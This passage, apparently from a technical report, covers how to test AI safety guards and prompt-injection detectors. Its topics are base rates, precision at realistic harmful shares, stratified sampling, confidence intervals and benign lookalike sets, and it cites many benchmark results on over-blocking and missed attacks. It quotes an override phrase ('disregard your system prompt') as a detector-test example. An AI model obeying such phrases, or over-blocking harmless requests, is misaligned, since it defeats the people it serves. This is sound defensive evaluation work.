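| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |

WildGuard-7B is missing because its figures do not correspond to whole numbers of prompts. The study reports 41.5% on the 145 new prompts, but 60 correct answers would be 41.4% and 61 would be 42.1%, possibly because some of its answers were not counted. Baygin and colleagues caution that such an inconsistency does not show that the experiment was wrong.

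After the correction, Young's general finding still holds for half of these guards, which catch far fewer of the new harmful prompts than of the public ones. The ranking by gap, which Young uses to suggest that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and Llama Guard 3 1B may suit organizations that expect new attacks, holds up less well. A small gap can mean that a guard was mediocre on the public prompts too. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B has a published gap of 37.9 points, yet it caught 43% to 50% of the new harmful prompts, close to the 46% to 53% that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught. It also passed 88.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 65.7% for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, so it would be the better guard for most buyers.

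Qwen3Guard-8B's overall recall of 82.0% is high because 800 of the 935 harmful prompts were public. The model flagged about 90% of the public prompts and about a third of the new ones. If half the harmful prompts had been public and half new, recall would have been between 60% and 63%. Balanced accuracy would have fallen from 86.6% to about 76%, even with the harmful share unchanged at 64.7%.

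## Choosing the shares and the number of items

The right mix depends on what someone will do with the result. A company about to install a guard wants to know how many of its users' messages the guard will wrongly block and how much harmful content will get through. A buyer comparing four guards wants to know which one is best and doesn't need a forecast for any particular product. A developer wants to find the guard's mistakes and will learn more from 300 difficult items than from 30,000 easy ones. A suite built for one of these purposes can mislead people who use it for another.

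*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), a study of detectors for jailbreaks and hijacking instructions, separates two of these purposes. Its "ranking view" covers how well a detector scores harmful prompts above harmless ones, which AUROC measures. Its "deployment view" covers whether the detector can allow or block each prompt while keeping false positives under a limit. Testers can measure ranking with any share of harmful items, but they need many harmless items to check a false-positive limit.

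Tests designed to find weaknesses are another case. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports results from deliberately difficult conversations alongside estimates from real traffic. OpenAI chose the difficult conversations because they are likely to draw a bad answer, and it warns that error rates on them do not represent production traffic. The figures below compare an updated GPT-5 with the previous version.

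| Area | Answers that fell short, difficult test | Reduction, difficult test | Estimated reduction, real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% |

OpenAI was testing a chat model, but a guard test has the same sampling problem. The difficult test showed the correct direction of change in all three areas, but in two of them it overstated how much improvement users would see.

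### How rare harmful requests are

Forecasting a guard's behavior in use requires an estimate of the harmful share in real traffic. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts, and 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The shares of weekly users are higher, at 0.07%, 0.15% and 0.15%. These figures show how rare a sensitive topic can be in general traffic, but they are not harmful shares in the sense used here, because a distressed message usually breaks no policy. OpenAI says the estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

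Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Flags include false alarms, so the harmful messages the newer system caught were at most 0.05% of traffic. Even if it caught only half of all harmful messages, they would make up no more than 0.1% of traffic. This system covers a narrow set of topics, and a guard that also covers insults, sexual content and fraud would find more harmful messages.

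About 7% of the user prompts in ToxicChat are harmful. For planted instructions, *PIDS-Bench* (2026) treats 999 benign inputs per injection as realistic. At that ratio, one detector's precision falls to 0.070, from 0.893 at nine benign inputs per injection. A tester without access to the product's own logs therefore has to consider harmful shares from about 0.01% to several percent, depending on the policy and the users.

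### Rare events and false alarms

Researchers who build intrusion detectors, programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in, had this problem long before guardrails existed. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. That makes 2 intrusive records in every 100,000. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false-alarm rate must be 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms are still real if recall drops to 0.7. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, at most about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect recall.

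Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a detector. People tend to overlook this because they ignore how rare the event is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In Axelsson's medical example, a test is right 99% of the time and the disease affects 1 person in 10,000, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson had no good data on how often intrusions happen, so the log figures were plausible assumptions. Axelsson also had to rely on studies of power stations and other industrial plants to argue that operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

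Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, shows how the problem can surprise a developer who knows the theory. Stamp trained detectors for commands that misuse legitimate Windows programs. The detectors reached an average precision of 0.998 and recall of 0.990 in testing, but raised far more false alarms than expected on a live stream of commands from many computers. Stamp attributed this to the base rate, which must be part of the explanation. But the paper gives no false-positive rate for the live stream, so the harmless commands there may also have been more varied than those in the test.

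### Copying real traffic

One response is to match the test's harmful share to the real-world share as closely as possible. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) made this a rule for testing Android malware detectors in *TESSERACT*, and they call a departure from it "spatial bias". They trained two published detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. With 90% malware in both training and testing, F1 was 0.94 for Drebin and 0.96 for MaMaDroid. With the same training data but 10% malware in the test, F1 fell to 0.45 and 0.30 respectively.

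Pendlebury and colleagues had four estimates of the real share of malicious apps: about 6%, 8%, 6–10% and 18.8%. They settled on 10%, partly because a lower share would have left too few malicious apps in each month of the test.

The raw precision from a test that copies traffic needs no correction, and if the testers draw its items from actual logs, the harmless ones have the wording, length and topics that the guard will receive in use. But when harmful items are rare, testers have to label many items to find enough of them. A random sample of 2,000 items contains about 200 harmful ones if the harmful share is 10%, but at 0.05% testers would have to label 400,000 items to find that many. The share also changes over time. In fraud detection it can vary tenfold from one day to the next, so a test that matches last month's traffic may not match next month's.

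### Equal halves

Many testers instead use equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. The test for *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a guard for AI agents that blocks both attacks and requests outside the agent's assigned role, has 996 turns to block and 1,004 to allow. An equal split suits comparisons of guards because it lets testers measure recall and FPR about equally well and makes accuracy equal to balanced accuracy. The objection is that the result understates how much false alarms matter. The table compares two of the paper's configurations.

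| | "+Iterated" | "Allow+Block" |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly blocked, of 996 | 949 | 976 |
| Wrongly blocked, of 1,004 | 36 | 82 |
| Accuracy | 95.9% | 94.9% |
| Precision in the test | 96% | 92% |
| Precision if 1% of turns should be blocked | 21% | 11% |

The two configurations have almost the same accuracy in the test, but the accuracy figures don't show the trade-off between false alarms and missed harmful turns. If only 1% of turns needed blocking, the second configuration would raise about twice as many false alarms for each correct flag as the first. But it misses fewer harmful turns, 20 compared with 47, so it could still be the better choice for some products.

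### Extra rare and difficult items

Testers who are looking for weaknesses often use a much larger share of difficult items than real traffic contains. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests how the language model Beam handles requests in four layers, from clearly harmless to clearly harmful, with 15 single-turn prompts per layer in each category of harm. Beam complied with 87.7% of clearly harmless requests but only 70.8% of harmless requests in the gray area. It refused or redirected 94.7% of clearly harmful requests but only 83.4% of harmful requests in the gray area. A random sample of traffic would probably have contained too few gray-area requests to reveal either gap.

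The weakness of such a test is its combined score, which depends on how many difficult items the testers included. The report gives a combined compliance rate of 81.5% on harmless requests. The rates for the two layers imply that about 63% of these requests were clearly harmless and 37% were gray. If only 10% had been gray, the same model would have scored 86.0%. Both figures are correct, but a combined score predicts what users will experience only if the test has the same share of gray requests as their own use.

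### Sampling by stratum and reweighting

Testers can avoid most of these objections by separating the items they collect from the traffic they want to describe. They choose the kinds of item that matter, collect enough of each to measure the guard's flag rate on it, and publish those rates. Then they state how common each kind is in some particular traffic and compute the score for that traffic. If Wₖ is the share of traffic in stratum k and rₖ is the guard's flag rate there:

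Precision = (sum of Wₖrₖ over the harmful strata) / (sum of Wₖrₖ over all strata)

The number of items of each type in the suite affects only how precisely testers can estimate each rate. Someone with a different mix of traffic can apply different weights to the rates without running the guard again.

*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) works out the two-class version. Its formula computes precision as if the positive share were a chosen reference value, π₀, and is equivalent to the rescaling of counts described earlier. Researchers had previously discarded items at random until the test had the desired share, repeated this many times and averaged the results. On a set of card payments of which 0.17% were fraudulent, the formula gave nearly the same values as 1,000 such repetitions. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the same correction for F1.

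Testers must choose the value of π₀ in the formula, and Siblini and colleagues suggest different values for different uses. A team that monitors a system over time can use the system's historical average. A supplier and a client can agree on a value in advance, so that a wave of attacks doesn't change whether the product meets its guarantee. For tests before a launch, they advise using the lowest share the team can foresee, because precision is worst there. They also caution that π₀ determines how heavily false positives count and can change which model ranks first. Testers should therefore fix it before they see the results, or report results for several values.

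Reweighting works only if the items in each stratum resemble the traffic it stands for, since a rate measured on polite, well-spelled benign prompts may not hold for real users. The guard's rates also have to stay the same when the mix changes. This is not true of a system that sets its threshold from the average score of each batch, so testers have to run such a system on each mix separately. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, tested a rule of this kind on models that judge whether a scene is safe. On one benchmark, the rule recovered about 66% of the accuracy lost to a badly placed threshold when half the scenes were unsafe, and 31% when 10% were unsafe.

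### Finding rare items in real traffic

Companies that can search their own logs can apply the same idea to them. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes that a classifier first sort comments into bins by how likely they are to break the rules. People then label a random sample from each bin, and the analyst combines the results, weighting each bin by its real size. A poor classifier makes the sampling less efficient but does not bias the result, because the final labels come from people. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives riskier items a higher chance of selection and then weights each sampled item by one divided by that chance.

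*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) measured the benefit of sampling by score band, using a model that finds paragraphs about wages in records of talks with firms. Most of the paragraphs are about other topics. The paper drew 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands and repeated the sampling 1,000 times. Compared with simple random sampling, this reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014 and that of the precision estimates from 0.045 to 0.036. If these figures are standard deviations, as their size suggests, simple random sampling would need about six times as many labels to estimate recall equally well.

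When some harmful messages get low risk scores, a few labeled items can change the estimated recall substantially. Suppose a log has 10,000 messages with high risk scores and 990,000 with low ones, and people label 1,000 from each group. They find 400 harmful messages in the first group, of which the guard catches 360, and one in the second, which it misses. Each labeled message represents 10 messages in the first group and 990 in the second, so the estimated number of harmful messages is 4,000 plus 990. Estimated recall is 3,600 / 4,990, or 72%. If the sample had not included the one harmful message from the second group, the estimate would have been 90%. Testers who use this method should report how much of the result depends on a few heavily weighted items, and may need to label more of the low-scoring group.

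### Shares in tests of hijacked-agent detectors

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) measured how much the choice of shares matters for detectors similar to guardrails. These detectors inspect the record of an agent's tool calls and decide whether planted instructions have taken it over. The researchers first audited eleven published evaluations. In test sets that contained both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share, and only four reported a measure that does not depend on a threshold. The researchers found these evaluations through targeted searches and say that they may have missed some.

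They then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions. The test pool had 831 attacked sessions, 600 ordinary benign ones and 225 hard benign ones, which they call "hard negatives". For the detectors they trained themselves, they set the threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. For AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request, they used its own decision rule. The table gives the precision each detector would have if 2% of sessions were attacked.

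| Detector | AUROC | Recall | FPR | Precision at 2% | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior only | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.054 | 294 |
| Behavior and tool names | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 203 |
| Sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 | 58 |
| AlignmentCheck, open model | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck, commercial model | 0.817 | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 | 324 |
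| Full text | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 15 |

The detector that uses behavior and tool names has an AUROC of 0.879. Its precision is about 0.80 on the test pool, where half the sessions are attacks, but only 0.076 at a 2% attack rate, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. The only detector with a precision above 0.5 at that rate reads the full text, and Abbasi and colleagues attribute its success to wording left behind by the program that generated the sessions.

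Abbasi and colleagues also changed which harmless sessions counted. The same detector flags 11.8% of benign sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision is 0.117 with benign sessions only, 0.076 with the pool's mixture (27% hard negatives), and 0.039 with hard negatives only. They conclude that precision depends as much on the mix of negatives as on how common attacks are, which is a little strong. With the pool's mixture, changing the attack rate from 1.0% to 3.2% moves precision across the same range, and nobody knows real attack rates that closely. At a 0.1% attack rate, precision would be 0.004, and at 10% it would be about 0.31. But testers choose the negatives, so they can report the mix exactly, which they can't do for the attack rate.

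An earlier version of the study discarded attacks at random until they made up 2% of the test. With 825 harmless sessions, that kept only 17 of the 831 attacks. The interval around one measure of the detector's ranking was 2.46 times as wide as the interval from keeping every session and reweighting. Since the width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of items, discarding the attacks lost about as much information as discarding five-sixths of the data.

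The exact precision figures come from synthetic sessions and mostly from detectors built for the study, so they are weak evidence about commercial products. The reporting advice still applies to those products. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC together with precision at stated attack rates, such as 1% to 10%, along with the FPR for each kind of harmless item and the recall for each pattern of attack.

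### How many items a rate needs

Once testers plan to report a rate for each stratum, they have to decide how many items will make it trustworthy. A guard that wrongly flags a fraction p of n harmless items has an approximate 95% interval of:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This works for rates in the middle of the range but breaks down near 0% and 100%. If the guard makes no errors at all, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the test had proved the guard perfect. The Wilson interval behaves better, with z = 1.96:

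(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Wrongly flagged | Measured FPR | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 2% to 40% |
| 10 of 250 | 4% | 2.2% to 7.2% |
| 100 of 2,500 | 4% | 3.3% to 4.8% |

Ten false alarms in 250 items are compatible with a true rate of 2% or of 7%. An operator might accept the first rate and reject the second. With only ten items, a guard that wrongly flagged one could be excellent or useless. To halve the width of an interval, testers need about four times as many items.

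When a guard makes no errors in n items, testers can say with 95% confidence that its true error rate is below about 3/n. This is because a guard with a true error rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of a clean result, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. To support a claim that the FPR is below 0.1%, testers therefore need about 3,000 harmless items without a single false alarm. One false alarm raises the number needed to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. A guard whose true rate is exactly 0.1% would pass the 3,000-item test only 5% of the time, and one whose true rate is 0.05% would pass only 22% of the time, so a developer who expects to make this claim should plan for more than 3,000 items.

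Published tests are often too small to support the claims readers will want to make. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) uses 50 benign and 50 jailbreak prompts. A perfect result on 50 items would show only that the error rate is probably below 6%.

*HE-Guardrail* (2026) has a larger test, with 1,805 benign prompts, and publishes the counts. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 33 of them (1.83%), GradSafe 3 (0.17%) and JBShield 1 (0.06%). Llama Guard's interval, 1.3% to 2.6%, is entirely above the other two. The intervals for GradSafe (0.06% to 0.49%) and JBShield (0.01% to 0.31%) overlap, so the test does not establish which of those two is better. JBShield also flagged none of the 1,000 hard benign prompts from OR-Bench, which supports an FPR below 0.3%. If the true rate were 0.3% across all traffic, and 0.05% of that traffic were harmful, six out of seven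 flags would be wrong even for a guard with perfect recall.

A fixed false-positive limit requires even more items. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of detectors for planted instructions, reports recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, on the grounds that real systems process far more clean tool outputs than injected ones. One of its test sets has 585 clean outputs, so the threshold depends on roughly the six that score highest, and replacing a few of them could move it noticeably. The paper also notes that each threshold was chosen on the same clean outputs used for the evaluation, which favors the detectors.

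Comparisons between guards can use fewer items if every guard sees the same ones. Suppose guard A wrongly flags 75 of 500 hard benign items and guard B flags 90. Their confidence intervals overlap, and if the guards had seen different items, the 3-point gap could easily be chance. But when the items are the same, testers can ignore every case where the guards agree. If A alone flagged 10 items and B alone flagged 25, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time with equally good guards, so the result is fairly good evidence that A makes fewer of these errors.

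### Near-duplicates and clusters

All these calculations assume that each item provides separate evidence. Many test sets contain groups of similar items, such as ten rewordings of one question or the same attack wrapped around twenty requests. A guard that wrongly flags one rewording will probably flag others. The usual correction divides the number of items by a "design effect":

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

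The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose 500 hard benign items consist of 50 questions with ten wordings each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is then 5.5, so the set provides about as much information as 91 independent items. For an FPR of 15%, the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 7.

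A correlation of that size is plausible. Barrios and Barrios found that, after removing the effect of the safe or unsafe label, between 26% and 55% of the variation in risk scores came from the underlying situation, depending on the benchmark. They measured scores, not errors, so the figures are only a rough guide to ρ. They computed intervals by repeatedly resampling whole groups, which kept the safe and unsafe versions of a scene together. Abbasi and colleagues similarly resampled user tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded agent runs, because its 2,686 sessions come from only 117 tasks.

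Testers can reduce the problem by removing near-copies and writing more distinct questions with fewer wordings of each. If they want to know whether wording matters, they should keep the variants but judge the stratum's size by the number of distinct questions.

### An example suite of 5,000 items

Suppose a team is testing a guard for a general chatbot. It collects 500 plain harmful items, 700 attack items, 3,000 ordinary benign items, 500 hard benign items and 300 borderline items. The team expects 0.5% of the traffic to be harmful, half of that to be attacks, and 1% of the traffic to be hard benign. It treats the rest as ordinary benign. It leaves the borderline items out of this calculation because their labels depend on the policy.

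| Stratum | Items | Flagged | Flag rate (95% interval) | Share of traffic | Flags per 200,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 500 | 475 | 95% (93% to 97%) | 0.25% | 475 |
| Attack | 700 | 490 | 70% (67% to 73%) | 0.25% | 350 |
| Ordinary benign | 3,000 | 15 | 0.5% (0.3% to 0.8%) | 98.5% | 985 |
| Hard benign | 500 | 75 | 15% (12% to 18%) | 1% | 300 |

In 200,000 messages, the guard would raise 2,110 flags, 825 of them correct, for a precision of about 0.39. In the suite, 965 of the 1,055 flags on these four strata are correct, for a precision of 0.91. A company that planned its review team around the suite's precision would expect about one false alarm in every 12 flags but would get about seven.

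The team also needs to know how uncertain the 0.39 is. For a score that is a weighted sum of rates, such as the overall share of traffic wrongly flagged, the variance is the sum over strata of:

Wₖ² × pₖ(1 − pₖ) / nₖ

Each stratum's variance is multiplied by the square of its weight, so the largest stratum usually contributes the most uncertainty. Propagating these variances gives an interval for precision of roughly 0.30 to 0.49. About 98% of that uncertainty comes from the ordinary benign items, where the result depends on just 15 flags, so adding another thousand attack items would hardly narrow the interval.

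For a fixed total, the variance of a weighted sum is smallest when testers make each nₖ proportional to Wₖ × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)). A stratum should therefore get more items if it makes up more of the traffic or if its rate is closer to 50%. For the FPR, the rule would divide the 3,500 harmless items into about 3,330 ordinary and 170 hard ones. Compared with that split, the team's own division widens the interval for the overall FPR by less than 4% but reduces the margin of error for the rate on hard benign items from 5 points to 3. Testers have to guess the rates before using the rule, so a small pilot test is a sensible start.

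The table extends the comparison to all 4,700 items outside the borderline group. The second column applies the same principle to precision, and the third shows what a random sample of the expected traffic would contain on average.

| | The team's suite | Best for estimating precision | Random sample of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 500 | 53 | 12 |
| Attack | 700 | 111 | 12 |
| Ordinary benign | 3,000 | 4,314 | 4,629 |
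| Hard benign | 500 | 222 | 47 |
| Interval for precision | 0.30 to 0.49 | 0.31 to 0.47 | 0.27 to 0.53 |
| Margin of error for recall on attacks | ±3 points | ±9 points | ±26 points |

The team's suite is only slightly worse on precision and far better on recall. If its 700 attack items were divided into seven methods of 100 items each, they would also give recall on each method to within about 9 points. The random sample has one advantage that the table does not show: it measures the shares of traffic as well as the guard's rates. In the other two columns, those shares are assumed to be known.

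That assumption can matter more than the sampling error. If harmful messages made up 0.1% of traffic instead of 0.5%, with the rest of the mix unchanged, the guard's precision would be 0.11. At 2%, it would be 0.72. If hard benign messages made up 3% of traffic instead of 1%, precision would fall to 0.31. Unless the team has measured its traffic, it should report precision at several plausible mixes and spend some of its labeling budget on a random sample of logs to see which mix is closest.

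## Choosing the harmless items

The same guard can wrongly flag 1% of one set of harmless texts and 20% of another, so a false-positive rate means little unless the reader knows which harmless texts the testers used. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) ran several guards on two harmless sets. PHTest contains questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito, and NotInject contains prompts with words common in attempts to hijack a model.

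| Guard | PHTest wrongly flagged | NotInject wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 23.0% | 1.5% |
| NemoGuard | 19.7% | 0.6% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 12.1% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6.8% | 0.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 5.2% | 0.3% |

Every guard in the table did at least seven times worse on PHTest than on NotInject. Developers built these guards mainly to recognize harmful requests, so words that suggest hijacking rarely trigger them. A detector of planted instructions would probably do worse on NotInject. Testers therefore need harmless items that resemble what their own guard is meant to block.

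Testers also need to score ordinary benign items separately from hard ones, which resemble harmful items. Suppose guard A wrongly flags 1% of ordinary items and 30% of hard ones, while guard B flags 3% and 10%. If the test uses only ordinary items, A looks three times better, and a buyer won't see that it blocks almost a third of the hard ones. B looks three times better on hard items alone, but a buyer who took its 10% as a forecast for everyday chat would expect far too many blocked messages. If the testers pool the two kinds, the result depends on the mix they picked. A has the lower rate when hard items make up less than about 9% of the harmless items, and B has the lower rate above that. Abbasi and colleagues found that the choice of mix also affects precision.

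### Spectrum bias

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, warned that a test looks better than it is if researchers try it only on patients with obvious disease and on healthy volunteers. In practice, doctors order the test for people with symptoms, many of whom have a different illness that can also produce a positive result.

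Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, measured its size across 218 evaluations of medical tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is higher for a better test:

Diagnostic odds ratio = [recall / (1 − recall)] / [FPR / (1 − FPR)]

Studies that compared known patients with a separate control group had odds ratios about three times as high (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5) as studies of the patients doctors would test in practice. A test with 80% recall and 80% specificity has an odds ratio of 16. Tripling that to 48 would make the test appear to have about 87% recall and 87% specificity.

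Everyday chat in a guardrail test is like the healthy volunteers in a study of a diagnostic test, and a suite with no other harmless items overstates the guard's accuracy. The remedy differs, though, because a doctor tests people who already look ill, so healthy volunteers don't belong in the study. A guard is more like medical screening of a whole population, since it checks every message and most are ordinary. Its test suite therefore needs both ordinary and hard harmless items, and leaving out either would be equally misleading.

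The factor of three doesn't carry over either, because the gap between the easy and hard groups depends on how difficult the tester makes the lookalikes. In medicine, researchers can look for real patients whose illnesses are easily confused with the one being tested for.

### Where harmless items come from

**Logged traffic** is the best source of ordinary items for a product that already has users. It also needs little labeling if the team only wants a false-positive rate. Suppose a guard flags 110 of 20,000 logged messages, and reviewers find that 80 of those are harmless. Nearly all of the 20,000 must be harmless too, so the false-positive rate is about 80 / 20,000, or 0.4%, and the reviewers have read 110 messages instead of 20,000. Even if 1% of the log were harmful, the rate would still round to 0.4%. This method can't measure recall, because nobody reads the messages that passed.

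Usage logs contain few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so a sample large enough to estimate the false-positive rate on ordinary requests may be too small to estimate it on these lookalikes. Logs also under-represent people who gave up after an earlier guardrail blocked them, and a new product has no logs.

**Public chat corpora** such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M fill that gap with real conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat. These corpora over-represent people trying out a chatbot, some of whom are trying to break it, so testers have to remove the real attacks before treating the rest as harmless. The corpora also contain few company documents and little output from software tools. Guard developers train on public corpora too, so a guard can score better on them than on new text.

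**Handwritten contrast pairs** have the clearest labels. If both prompts in an XSTest pair (Röttger et al.) contain the word "kill" but only one is harmful, a guard that reacts only to that word will get one of them wrong. Sets written by hand are small, and XSTest over-represents short questions built around a few patterns. A Stanford catalog of 81 language models' answers to XSTest now lists the set as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well.

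Guards' F1 scores on XSTest still vary widely, from 0.41 to 0.95 in tests by Lek and colleagues. But WildGuard, which scored highest, wrongly flagged 23% of the prompts in PHTest, so a good result on XSTest is weak evidence of how a guard will handle other harmless prompts that look harmful.

**Harmless prompts seeded with trigger words** let testers adjust the difficulty. NotInject has 339 prompts, split equally into groups with one, two or three trigger words per prompt. The Granite guard's false-positive rate rose from 1.8% to 5.3% to 10.6% across the groups, so its overall rate depends on how many trigger words the prompts contain. Such sets over-represent one cause of false alarms, suspicious vocabulary. *PIDS-Bench* reports that NotInject's developers warned it may understate over-blocking on realistic prompts from varied fields.

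Language models can write **harmless lookalikes** in large numbers. For *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from more than 150 policy documents in eight areas, including finance, law and education. They had language models with weak safety training write texts that break a specific rule, then had a model rewrite each text to keep the topic but obey the rule. The dataset has over 100,000 items, about half of them harmless.

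A rewritten item is correctly labeled harmless only if the rewrite removed all the harm. If some remains, a guard that correctly flags the item is scored as raising a false alarm, so testers who use this method should have people check a sample. Model-written items also share a style that real users may not have, and all of them are close to violations. On the social media part, the guards had an average precision of 0.70 and an average recall of 0.48. If half the items were harmful and half harmless, a guard with exactly those figures would wrongly flag about 20% of the harmless ones. The guards miss more than they wrongly flag, which is why Kang and colleagues call them conservative, but no chatbot could block 20% of its users' harmless messages.

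OR-Bench is another large set of model-written prompts. Its hard subset contains about 1,000 that even leading models tend to refuse. Selecting prompts that models have already failed on is a good way to find mistakes, but it raises the measured error rate and puts guards that resemble those models at a disadvantage.

**Material from the deployment's own field** can expose problems that general sets miss. In *PIDS-Bench*, a small detector based on a fine-tuned DistilBERT model wrongly flagged 0.2% of medical texts, 1.0% of financial texts and 2.9% of computer code, but 25.4% of legal texts, which came from the European Court of Human Rights. The legal rate varied widely between five training runs, so the exact figure is unreliable. However, a simpler detector based on word counts flagged 25.2% of the same legal texts and almost none of the medical ones, so the problem with legal language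 is probably real. A law firm would want to know this before buying either detector, but an average over the four fields would have made the problem look much smaller. A team's own material is still limited because it covers only the uses the team already knows about.

### PIDS-Bench

Of these studies, *PIDS-Bench* covers harmless items most thoroughly. It tests detectors of prompt injection, instructions that try to override what an AI system was told to do. The main collection has 35,000 prompts for training, validation and testing, about half of them attacks. Five further sets each test for weakness on one kind of prompt: lookalikes, attacks disguised with odd characters, prompts from specialist fields, prompts in unusual formats, and rarer types of attack.

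The lookalike set has 1,472 harmless prompts. The researchers took 872 of them from three public corpora, selecting prompts about security, system prompts or instructions. They did not use detector flags to choose prompts, so the set avoids the selection by failure that affects OR-Bench's hard subset. They wrote the other 600 themselves, in eight families such as security education, role-play and technical documentation. One researcher checked the labels of 200 lookalikes and rejected three, and a second annotator agreed on all but one, so wrong labels are too rare to explain the results below.

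The study compares seven detectors. The researchers trained the first three on the benchmark's own training data and tested the other four as released.

| Detector | F1, main test | Lookalikes from public corpora flagged | Lookalikes written for the test flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| Fine-tuned DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word-count model | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
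| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |

The fine-tuned DeBERTa model has the best F1 and wrongly flags only 1.2% of the ordinary harmless prompts in the main test, but it blocks almost a third of the harmless security-related prompts from public corpora. Its diagnostic odds ratio falls by a factor of about 36 when these replace the ordinary prompts, compared with a factor of three in the medical studies.

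The detectors also rank differently on the two kinds of lookalike. ProtectAI's detector has the lowest false-positive rate on prompts from public corpora, while Llama Guard 3 1B has the lowest on prompts written for the test. The last two detectors in the table have low false-positive rates, but both catch fewer than half of the attacks.

Vocabulary explains part of the over-blocking. The word-count model gave a 72% probability of attack to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. A fixed list of suspicious phrases matched only 3.5% of the attacks in the main test but 22.9% of the lookalikes.

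#### No threshold meets both targets

Raising the threshold was not enough to fix the false alarms while keeping F1 high. The study set two targets, an F1 of at least 0.95 on the main test and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the lookalikes from public corpora. It tried the whole range of thresholds on the three detectors it had trained, and no detector met both targets in any training run. With F1 kept at 0.95, the lowest average false-positive rates were 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-count model and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

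Raising the threshold helps little because the detectors give high scores to the lookalikes they wrongly flag. In one training run, DeBERTa scored 32% of all lookalikes at 0.9 or higher and 63% at 0.1 or lower.

The first target is strict because an F1 of 0.95 requires a recall of about 90% even with no false alarms. A team that can accept more missed attacks can reduce false alarms further. DistilBERT could get its false-alarm rate on the whole lookalike set down to 10%, and even to 5%, at a recall of 79%. But the researchers found that threshold by looking at the lookalikes' labels, so a team should not expect to match this result, though it is possible.

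#### Training on lookalikes

The researchers then added 419 harmless lookalikes, similar to those they had written for the test, to the training data and retrained the two neural detectors.

| False-positive rate | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalikes written for the test | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| Lookalikes from public corpora | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
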